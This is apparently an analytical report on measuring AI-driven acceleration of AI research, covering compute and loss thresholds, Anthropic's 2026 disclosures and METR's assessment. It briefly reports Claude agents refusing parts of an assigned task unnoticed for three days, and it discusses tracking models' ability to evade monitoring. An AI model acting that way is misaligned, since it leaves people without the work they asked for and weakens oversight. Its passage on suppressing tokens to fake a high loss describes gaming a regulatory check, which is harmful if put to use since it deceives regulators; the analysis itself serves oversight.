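A compute threshold also weakens over time even if no developer evades it. If algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, training with 10²⁵ operations produces as much capability as training with 9 × 10²⁵ did two years earlier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. When Anthropic supported SB 53, a California law, it described 10²⁶ as a starting point for regulation. It now recommends 10²⁵ for large developers, and expects that threshold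 to cover more of its own models because it believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) says the disclosed figures include RL, so Anthropic did not get below 10²⁶ by leaving out a stage. A reply there notes that, given the word "most", the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more. backslashN sees the disclosure as bad news for plans to control AI by monitoring large computing clusters, since smaller clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous models.

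Pachocki's proposed limits on pretraining loss are easier to get around. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used in reply on 4 December. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

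A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss sets a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound.

A developer can also make loss look worse on purpose. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never writes the letter Z. It gives any token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite. A smaller change could be harder to spot. Cutting the probability of 1% of the test tokens by a factor of a million would raise average loss by 0.01 × 13.8, or about 0.14. A model with a loss of 0.76, the level OpenAI links to groundbreaking mathematics, would then appear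 to have a loss of 0.90, close to GPT-4's.

Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining would reward companies for getting more out of RL. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Kaplan thinks this route carries a greater risk of models departing from what people intended. Anthropic has thousands of RL training environments and says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has an interest in how any limit is designed, but OpenAI's o3 supports the warning, since OpenAI got large gains from RL even without a limit to avoid.

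A limit would also complicate the search for acceleration. Larsen and colleagues point out that researchers would keep finding better algorithms that their companies could not fully use. If efficiency grows threefold a year, six months of unused progress is a 1.7-fold gain. A company that applied it all when the limit ended would show a sudden jump, which observers could mistake for AI-driven feedback. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit, because they expect others to notice blatant gaming and think the standard could improve with use.

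### Defences and their costs

Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, considers some distortion unavoidable, so a defence can only reduce it.

Secret or frequently changed tests stop developers from training on the exact questions. The Slay the Spire sequel is modest evidence that this works, since it helped to separate GPT-6 Astra's skill from its memory of the original game. But new tests are expensive, because timing people on long tasks can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding faulty questions, and it does not prevent selective reporting, because a developer can take a secret test 27 times and publish the best result. Changing the questions is not enough either, since training on old Arena prompts still helped even though visitors supply new ones every day.

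Using several measures together makes a false alarm less likely if their errors are independent. In the first section's example, where feedback was real in one year out of ten, a single alarm was right 31% of the time. If three such indicators had independent errors and all went off, they would be right 88% of the time. If they always made the same errors, the figure would stay at 31%. Waiting for all three independent indicators would also miss more years of real feedback, because each goes off in 80% of those years but all three would go off together in only 51%.

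Some evidence suggests that combining measures helps. Ranking models by loss alone would have put GPT-4.5 above o3, and a capability score corrects that. Kaplan wants companies to track capability after all training, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Chan and colleagues say companies can fairly easily track headcount, the distribution of computing power and computing's share of research spending, but that reviewing how well oversight worked takes the most effort.

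Outside access to raw data addresses a different problem, which is that companies control what they publish. Anthropic acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside companies. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its February 2026 risk report. Kaplan proposes going further by placing independent auditors inside companies, and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, has announced a pilot of this kind with OpenAI.

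The Arena study is good evidence that raw data helps, because no one could have found the private versions from the published ranking alone. But companies that share such data risk exposing trade secrets. To check compliance with a limit on loss, Larsen and colleagues think auditors might have to read the training code and data, then retrain a model to recover abilities its developer had hidden, and few people have the skills to do this. If a company chooses what auditors see, they can also miss whatever it leaves out.

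Measures that are hard to fake need less policing, but they may be hard to fake in only one direction. A low loss is fairly good evidence of progress because a developer can hardly fake one without leaking the test text into training. But a developer can easily fake a high loss, so a high loss is poor evidence that a company has respected a limit. A computer-checked proof of a famous open problem is very hard to fake, but a company can keep it secret, and it shows progress only in mathematics.

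Records of spending and staffing are harder to distort in either direction, because changing them substantially usually means spending money or doing without staff. They still have loopholes. A company that replaced employees with contractors, for example, would reduce its headcount even if AI had taken over none of their work.

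## Why developers may overstate or conceal acceleration

An AI company decides which internal findings to announce, how to word them and whom to tell. It has reasons both to overstate and to understate how fast its research is moving, and which reasons are stronger depends on the audience.

### Incentives in both directions

Investors pay more for a company if they expect its lead to grow. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the share filing that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or getting AI to improve itself, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails.

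Recruits and customers are also drawn to a leading company, but some want it to be responsible as well. Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. A warning about acceleration can therefore help a company by making it look both powerful and careful. It can also build support for the company's policy proposals. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds its own successors, and lawmakers are more likely to want such limits if they believe AI research is already speeding up.

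Developers also have reasons to conceal acceleration. Rivals can learn a lot just from hearing that a method works. A finding of rapid acceleration may trigger a company's own safety commitments, bring new regulation or alarm the public.

| Statement | Main audience | Likely bias | Cost of a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public essay | Public, recruits, politicians | Overstatement | Mostly reputation |
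| Safety report | Regulators, safety researchers | Understatement, if a finding would trigger duties | Fines, loss of trust |
| Share filing | Investors | Overstated prospects, but also long lists of risks | Lawsuits, penalties from the securities regulator |
| Private briefing | Outside evaluators | Either | The evaluator may find contrary data and publish a criticism |

Developers face far greater legal liability for misleading investors in a public offering than for misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. It also caps fines at $1 million per violation, about 0.0001% of the $965 billion at which investors reportedly valued Anthropic in mid-2026. Investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration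 statement contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact, and they generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Lawyers therefore err on the side of listing risks, so a warning in a share filing is weaker evidence of hype than the same warning in an essay.

### The June report and the charge of marketing

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, gives figures for code and staff productivity and describes several tests of research ability. In one test, Claude had to speed up code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3× in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52× in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4×. Anthropic warned in a footnote that these results were not real-world training speed-ups.

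Another test used 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. Mythos Preview saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which knew how the session had ended, judged that step better than the researcher's 64% of the time. Anthropic said it had picked moments when the person did badly. On 127 moments when the person did well, the models won about 20% of the time, a result Anthropic reported only in a footnote. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, Claude would have won about 42% of the time.

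In the most ambitious case, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential, while two researchers recovered 23% in about a week. But the agents worked for 800 hours in total, roughly ten times as long as the researchers. People also chose the problem and how to score it, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

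Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* calls Anthropic's report essentially marketing. The report appeared days after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares. Nobody had independently audited its figures, and Anthropic did not separate the effect of AI from that of computing power, data and human research. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the report a "bait and switch" because it showed faster coding under human direction, not a system improving itself. Anthropic also said it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that this was a genuine call to slow down, and the offer does not require Anthropic to do anything until its rivals accept.

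Anthropic said that full self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reported that Anthropic had said AI might be "on the cusp" of it, so readers of the coverage could get a stronger message than readers of the original.

Anthropic's worst overstatement was probably its argument that "a conservative reading of our evidence still implies compounding acceleration". It reasoned that even if Claude never learns to choose good research directions, people can do that and leave the rest to Claude. Suppose choosing directions takes 5% of a researcher's time and Claude takes over the other 95%. Each researcher could then direct 20 times as much work, but the gain could not grow beyond 20-fold unless AI also sped up the choice of directions. Anthropic's evidence did not show that AI would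 speed up that part.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, by contrast, criticizes Anthropic for understating the risks of self-improving AI and the difficulty of controlling it. Both criticisms can be true, since a company can exaggerate what its AI does now and still underestimate what later AI could do.

### The August risk report

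Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, had the narrower purpose of judging whether the company's models had reached the threshold for automated research in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments. Anthropic said they had not. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic was less confident than before because its models were starting to outpace its best internal tests.

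*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version, which put the speed-up below a factor of 2, with the private version that Anthropic gave METR. The private version's central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought it more likely to be too high than too low. But the private version also contained the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version.

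At 1.97 times the old pace, a company makes two years' progress in a year and about six days. "Less than 2" was accurate as a central estimate, but it would have been just as accurate if the estimate had been 1.2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. If the estimate of 1.97 had a typical error of 10%, there would be about a 44% chance that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would lower that chance, but not enough to justify leaving out the possibility.

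METR concluded that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, a milder finding than some readers assumed. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it. The two views are compatible if the chance that the models had crossed it was, say, 30%.

Readers could also misunderstand what the factor of 2 measured. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) described it as the speed of research compared with research without AI, but the threshold refers to the pace at which AI capabilities improve. By Redwood Research's formula from the section on productivity, doubling the speed of research makes overall progress only about 1.7 times as fast.

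### How the threshold's wording decides the answer

The July 2026 policy gives two ways to reach the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic says is not close. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, which the policy defines as two years' worth of baseline progress in one year.

Cotra paraphrases the second route as two conditions:

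1. Anthropic must "observe or expect" overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research.
2. The speed-up must be "plausibly attributable" to AI automating the research, and not to growth in computing power or other inputs.

Zinner adds a further requirement from the policy, that continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

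Suppose a company's pace is 1.8 times the baseline, it expects 2.3 times next year, and it sees a 40% chance that AI is responsible for a substantial part of the gain. The company has met the policy's threshold as written. The same data would not meet the threshold if the policy said only "observe", or if it said "probably" instead of "plausibly".

The choice of baseline matters as much. If an index usually rose by 14 points a year before AI helped, but rose by 20 points a year during one extended period, a new pace of 30 points a year is 2.1 times the usual rate but only 1.5 times the fastest. Anthropic has changed the baseline in its definition, along with other parts.

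| | Policy of October 2024 | Policy of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Average pace from early 2018 to early 2024 | Expected pace without significant help from AI, and the fastest extended pace observed without it |
| What has to double | Yearly growth in effective compute, in logarithms | Pace of progress in capabilities |
| AI's role | AI causes the acceleration | AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it |

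Anthropic's 2024 policy put average growth in effective compute at about 35× a year, so a doubled pace meant 35², or roughly 1,000×, a year. That gave outsiders a number to check, although effective compute is hard to measure. The new baseline makes the threshold harder to reach, while the word "plausibly" makes it easier, so the revision's overall effect is unclear.

In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) complained that the company's argument overlooked the danger of substantial acceleration before full automation. The new text also addresses that case in detail. The commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* calls the new wording acceptable but harder to parse. Its larger concern is that AI companies don't treat thresholds literally. If a model crossed one in a way that seemed harmless, the commentary predicts that the company would change the threshold or find another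 way to ignore the event.

### The share filing

The threshold then appeared in a document for investors, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to offer shares to the public for the first time. Zinner compares the filing's risk warnings with those in two later amendments.

In October, Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it amended the filing to add that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings on 5 November. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall pace and its expectations for future models, not on the observed abilities of current ones. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

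A day before the last amendment, Anthropic wrote in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

It is reasonable to let expectations count because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for a clear trend will act late. But the filing does not specify the future models, the expected speed-up or the date. A company whose pace is 1.6 times the baseline and rises by 10% a year will reach twice the baseline in a little over two years. Whether it today "expects" a doubling depends on how far ahead it looks.

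The sequence could suggest that METR forced the admission. Anthropic issued its warning on 2 November, before METR published, but it had the right to redact METR's report and so presumably already knew the conclusions. Outside scrutiny may well have influenced the timing. Legal risk is another possible explanation, since omitting from the filing a fact that METR had just made public would have been dangerous during a share sale.

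Anthropic could admit that it had met the threshold without having to stop training. According to Zinner, the policy calls for what Anthropic calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it records critical development work and uses AI to look for threats from staff and AI systems. It also plans more security research, better tests of its safeguards and systematic checks of whether its models behave as intended. These measures cost money and may slow some work, but a pause would be far more expensive. Anthropic therefore had less reason to hide the result than if the policy had required it to stop training.

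### OpenAI's statements

On 2 June 2026, two days before Anthropic's report, OpenAI made a similar claim in a proposal for federal AI rules, saying it saw "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in current systems. Like Anthropic, it was warning about acceleration while trying to influence the rules. Tom's Hardware also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calling the company's coding agent Codex "a very early version of an AI researcher".

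Neither statement includes a number, so later evidence can hardly prove either wrong. Anthropic's "less than a factor of 2" was vague, but METR could compare it with a calculation. OpenAI's pretraining losses, published in November, are more useful because other researchers can fit their own trends to them. However, they don't show how much of the improvement came from AI.

OpenAI published a series of measurements that did not establish the cause, while Anthropic let METR publish a conclusion about the cause but redacted much of the evidence behind it. Anthropic's stated reason was to keep useful information from rivals. That is credible for details of training methods, but it would also be an excuse for removing embarrassing material, and readers cannot tell which kind Anthropic removed.

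Smaller companies have incentives to exaggerate too. The Chinese developer MiniMax marketed its M2.7 model in March as "self-evolving" and said that the model had done a large share of its own reinforcement-learning research. Tom's Hardware notes that the supporting benchmarks were internal and that nobody had replicated them.

### Hype, understatement or honest uncertainty

The charge of hype fits parts of the June report, especially its claim about compounding, but it fits the August report poorly. Anthropic left out the sentence saying that it might already have exceeded a factor of 2, which a company that wanted only to impress investors would have published. The commentary on the August report also credits Anthropic with disclosing mistakes it could have kept quiet. For example, Benzinga cites Claude agents that refused parts of an assigned task without anyone noticing for three days.

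Understatement is better documented, because METR could compare a public text with a private one. But Anthropic gave METR the private text and allowed it to reveal the difference, which a company trying to hide the figure would be unlikely to do. Low estimates were also common among people with no shares to sell. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one. Most likely, Anthropic was uncertain and chose the more reassuring wording for the public, but its motive is unknown.

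Both problems can also occur in the same document. In November 2025 the researcher Hjalmar Wijk, in a post that wunan shared on LessWrong, suspected that Anthropic's staff had overestimated how much Claude Opus 4.5 improved their productivity. He also thought that Anthropic had given very little evidence to rule out dramatic acceleration, so its reassurance may have been too strong.

Dated forecasts would help separate bias from uncertainty. If a company published a range for its rate of progress every quarter, an honest forecaster should sometimes be too high and sometimes too low. Six independent misses would all fall in the same direction by luck about once in 32 times. Successive forecasts of one trend are not independent, so evaluators would need to compare the company's record with those of outsiders who had seen the same data. If both groups had guessed too low by similar amounts,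 the misses probably came from a surprising trend rather than bias.

An evaluator could also check whether a company gives its board, its investors and the public the same estimate, and whether its redactions mostly remove evidence pointing in one direction. Spending is informative too, because a company that privately expects its research pace to double should be planning its computing power, hiring and security accordingly.

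These checks require access that outsiders rarely have. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. This would let lawmakers see the redacted evidence, and a false answer would have much more serious consequences than a false statement in an essay. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who are supposed to have access similar to an employee's. They could read internal forecasts before anybody knows the outcome, so the company could not later show them only the forecasts that came true.

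## An outside team's assessment inside Anthropic, 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data and question its staff about how much AI was speeding up its research. METR published its assessment on 5 November. It is the best evidence yet that AI-driven feedback has begun, but most of the material it is based on is secret.

### Access and independence

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the project for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and staff use of AI. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also supplied metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, its own analyses of how much AI helped, and forecasts for a future model.

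METR worked only from records and interviews. Brinsa reports that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. One of the most useful records was the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees, because it let METR put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

METR took no payment, and Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that it is funded by donations. Anthropic did give METR free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR noted that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions, a pressure that is harder to remove.

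Anthropic could decline individual requests, though it gave METR more access than METR had expected. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached any conclusion about that division.

### A doubled pace, with wide margins

Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR said that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it.

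The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). dprkay puts the new trend at about 29 points a year, which implies an old trend of about 15.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of analysing the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of them fit about equally well. Much of the spread comes from assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, which can determine whether the data show a doubling in the rate of improvement. Suppose Anthropic's models took eight months to get from mastering one group of tasks to mastering a harder one. The models improved at 15 points a year if the harder group is 10 points more difficult, but at 30 points a year if it is 20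 points more difficult.

When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make the later rise look too steep and favour a figure nearer 1.4. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the comparison with other developers misleading and favour a figure nearer 1.9.

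### How much of it is due to AI

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, so AI's help alone would give a pace about 1.7 times the old one. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

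Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. dprkay counts two mentions of hiring among the 11 researchers METR quotes, and points to a quotation in which a researcher's preferred explanation is a "non-AI factor" that Anthropic redacted.

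METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life". Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and say whether the findings depended on what was missing. METR stated prominently that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

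Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said they protected details that could help other labs go faster.

Full publication might not settle the argument. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. But publication would at least let outsiders debate those interpretations, whereas now they can only decide how far to trust METR.

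### From a doubled pace to tenfold researchers

Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version. The day after METR published, Cotra argued that a doubled pace implies a far larger effect on researchers, perhaps tenfold. The argument has four steps:

1. AI has roughly doubled the growth of effective compute.
2. Training compute is growing no faster than before, so better algorithms must supply all the extra progress. Cotra puts the necessary speed-up in algorithms at 2.5 to 3 times, widened to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share are uncertain.
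3. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, research speed rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
4. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the new pace, researchers need still more help just to maintain it, which brings the figure to about 10.

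The first three steps can be written as a formula:

labour uplift = (1 + (P − 1) / s)²

*P* is the pace of progress that AI's help would produce, relative to the old pace, and *s* is the share of normal progress that comes from algorithms. If the pace doubles (*P* = 2), *s* = 2/3 gives 2.5² = 6.25 and *s* = 1/2 gives 3² = 9.

The fourth step depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose each year's worth of discoveries at the old pace doubles the labour needed for the next. Six months at 2.5 times that pace produce 1.25 years' worth of discoveries, which is 0.75 more than the old pace would have produced. This multiplies the labour needed by 2^0.75, or about 1.7, and raises the 6.25 to about 10.5.

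Cotra calls the result very uncertain, and it is more sensitive to METR's estimate than it may look. The next table omits the fourth step and uses 2/3 for *s* and 80% for AI's share of the acceleration.

| Overall pace | Pace from AI's share alone | Speed-up in algorithms | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.24× | 1.4× | 1.8× |
| 1.4× | 1.32× | 1.5× | 2.2× |
| 1.9× | 1.72× | 2.1× | 4.3× |
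| 3× | 2.6× | 3.4× | 11.6× |

METR would not have been surprised by the figures in the first or last row, and the uplifts they require differ by a factor of more than six. The required uplift also depends on giving labour and compute equal weight. Redwood Research considered exponents for labour from 0.30 to 0.70 plausible. If AI is credited with the full doubling, those exponents would require uplifts from 21× down to 3.7×.

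Tenfold uplift is an extraordinary claim. Cotra compares it to a time warp in which a researcher gets ten days to think, read and talk for every day that passes outside. This would achieve much more than adding nine colleagues.

### The match with the staff's 12×

Cotra finds it striking that Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 12× from internal models. Brinsa explains that this was the average answer in informal Slack polls in October, where staff voted with emoji on how much faster the most capable internal model made them at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

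Caution about the emoji polls was justified. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR had already cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions, and an emoji poll is cruder than the survey METR was criticising. The polls also asked about speed, whereas Cotra's argument depends on uplift across the whole job. If speed and value differed as much as they did in METR's survey of technical workers, who reported 3× for speed and 1.4× to 2× for value, the 12× figure would shrink to about 6× to 8×.

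Other estimates do little to confirm the figure. Kwa (2026) concluded only that coding agents gave an uplift of more than 2× in the second quarter, assuming that the extra code was as good as the old. That is consistent with tenfold by October but does not suggest it. Anthropic had claimed in the spring that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of about 40×. If that was correct, even a literal 12× could not have doubled the pace. The agreement between 10 and 12 gives Cotra's argument some support, since an average of 2× would have counted strongly against it, but it does not confirm the number.

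### Shorter timelines or an intelligence explosion

If the uplift keeps growing as models improve, acceleration compounds, and Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that this kind of extrapolation combines. The first is that AI will soon fully automate AI research. The second, usually called an intelligence explosion, is that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, even with a fixed supply of compute.

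Davidson took METR's findings as strong evidence for the first, because AI was better at research than Davidson had realised and was improving faster. After going through each link in the feedback loop, Davidson updated only moderately on the second.

- **Better models to more research labour.** A moderate rise in capability scores seems to have produced a large rise in useful labour, so this link is much stronger than Davidson had thought.
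- **More labour to more research.** Extra labour has roughly doubled the pace without a matching acceleration in compute. That contradicts economists who expected the slower-growing input to hold everything back. A shortage of compute for experiments could still bite later, and some algorithms may be discoverable only by training at larger scales.
- **More research to better models.** Some recent progress, such as the gains from RL, came easily and did not need much extra effort. Davidson thinks this link is a little stronger than expected.

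The loop's strength depends on all three links. If the first became twice as strong but a compute shortage later halved the second, the loop would be no stronger than before. Davidson concludes that an explosion may or may not happen, but adds that even without one, full automation would make progress two to three times as fast, and thinks society could not handle that pace.

This reasoning has the same weak point as METR's assessment, because the first two updates depend on the claim that AI labour caused the speed-up. Davidson recognises this, but points out that sceptics who reject the claim strengthen the third link. If progress has become faster and AI labour is not the reason, research must be turning into better models more easily than people thought.

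### The critics' alternative

The most serious objection comes from nostalgebraist, who compared Anthropic's record on the public capability index with OpenAI's. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's pace did not change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with the first speedup, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. nostalgebraist asks why the second should be anything other than the same benefit from RL, reaching Anthropic a year later.

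In the comparison, two companies each sped up once, which also undermines the impression that the industry keeps accelerating. If the best available models had sped up twice, they would now be improving at four times the original pace, and they are not. The comparison suggests a third explanation for METR's figure of 1.4. OpenAI's break falls inside METR's baseline period and would have made the industry's earlier trend steeper.

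METR's account is partly compatible with this. METR already allows that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025, when nostalgebraist's break occurs, and its 80% figure is for October 2026. A late benefit from RL should also have begun to fade as Anthropic used it up. Evidence about why progress was still fast a year later could distinguish the two accounts, but Cotra notes that METR's reasons on this point are redacted.

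dprkay accepts a doubling but thinks it is recent, with a pace of more like 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026. A new model cannot speed up research on the day staff receive it. They have to learn to use it, and the next model then takes months to train. When dprkay let the trend change ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview appeared, and allowed for a jump at that model, the later slope was 1.69 times the earlier one. The growth of Anthropic's own estimates fits a rising pace. About six weeks before METR published, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to Mowshowitz. But a few extra data points can move such estimates just as far.

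dprkay also guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows 1.5- to 2-fold a year. Steady hiring is part of the baseline, so it could explain an acceleration only if it had sped up or if the new recruits were unusually good.

### The finding tested against each error

To explain the whole result, an error would have to add about 14 AECI points in a year, which is the difference between the new trend and the old one. The table shows which way each error would push the conclusion and how far the evidence addresses it.

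| Possible error | Likely effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Speed-up too high | Answered publicly as an explanation for most of it |
| Saturation | Either direction | Open |
| Changed elicitation | Speed-up too high | Open |
| Faster growth in training compute | AI's share too high | Answered only in redacted evidence |
| A one-off method | AI's share too high | Answered only in redacted evidence |
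| An unusually slow baseline | Speed-up too high | Open |
| Gaming | Speed-up too high | Open |
| Selective disclosure | Either direction | Open |

Contamination is too small an effect to explain the acceleration. On the public index, a 14-point gain is enough to raise a score from 50% to about 75% on WeirdML and to about 95% on ARC-AGI. For leaks to produce those increases, half the questions on the first test and nine-tenths on the second would have to be in the later models' training data but not in the earlier models'. Anthropic's scale differs from the public one, so this comparison is rough. But the AECI draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private, and nobody could plausibly leak that much of them by accident. A small leak might account for a tenth or two of the 1.9.

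Bot Mutiny notes that METR lists Anthropic's increasingly saturated benchmarks as a limitation. Besides hiding progress, saturation makes the estimated speed-up less certain. As fewer benchmarks remain hard, the newest models' scores depend more on assumptions about how hard the remaining ones are. These assumptions can move the estimate almost anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9.

A change in elicitation could have an effect large enough to explain the entire acceleration. At five points per doubling of the time horizon, 14 points correspond to a horizon about seven times as long. The UK's AI Security Institute got a gain of that size on cybersecurity tasks just by raising the token budget. If Anthropic had given much bigger budgets only to its later models, it could have produced the acceleration without noticing. That is unlikely, because scores on many benchmarks rise far less with extra tokens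 and the break in Anthropic's trend also appears in the public index. Scores for old and new models at the same token budgets would rule it out.

METR had compute figures for each kind of training and expressed more confidence about training compute than about any other cause. This does not contradict the evidence that Mythos Preview was an unusually large model. dprkay suggests that METR may have meant only the steeper slope, not the jump. A different gap remains because Anthropic dropped the check. Moving compute from safety work to capabilities would speed up progress without any growth in total compute or help from AI. For example, Redwood Research's formula implies that raising the capabilities share of experimental compute from 60% to 90% would make capabilities research 20% faster.

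The public evidence is mixed on whether a one-off method caused the acceleration. There is a precedent, since Epoch AI traced the industry's earlier acceleration to reasoning models. But Brinsa reports that newer unreleased models led METR to consider a lasting change in the trend more plausible than a single jump. Those models may be weaker evidence than they seem. Two of them share dates with public models, and dprkay infers that they are versions of the same pretrained models, in which case they would not be independent observations. Even a lasting change could come from RL, as nostalgebraist argues, and readers cannot see METR's case that it came from AI's help with research.

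METR names a slow baseline as a reason the true acceleration could be lower. The comparison period lasted only about 19 months. If Anthropic's underlying pace in those months was 21 points a year, and its scores rose by only 15 a year because its models were poorly suited to the tests, the speed-up is 1.4. More data on new models cannot resolve this uncertainty about the older models.

There is less reason to game a private index than a public leaderboard, since a high AECI score doesn't attract customers. Researchers who use the index to guide their work can still tune their models to it unintentionally. METR's estimate also concerns well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to train for, and METR says the link to broader ability is uncertain. Some of the acceleration could therefore be real improvement on benchmark-style tasks, with less improvement elsewhere.

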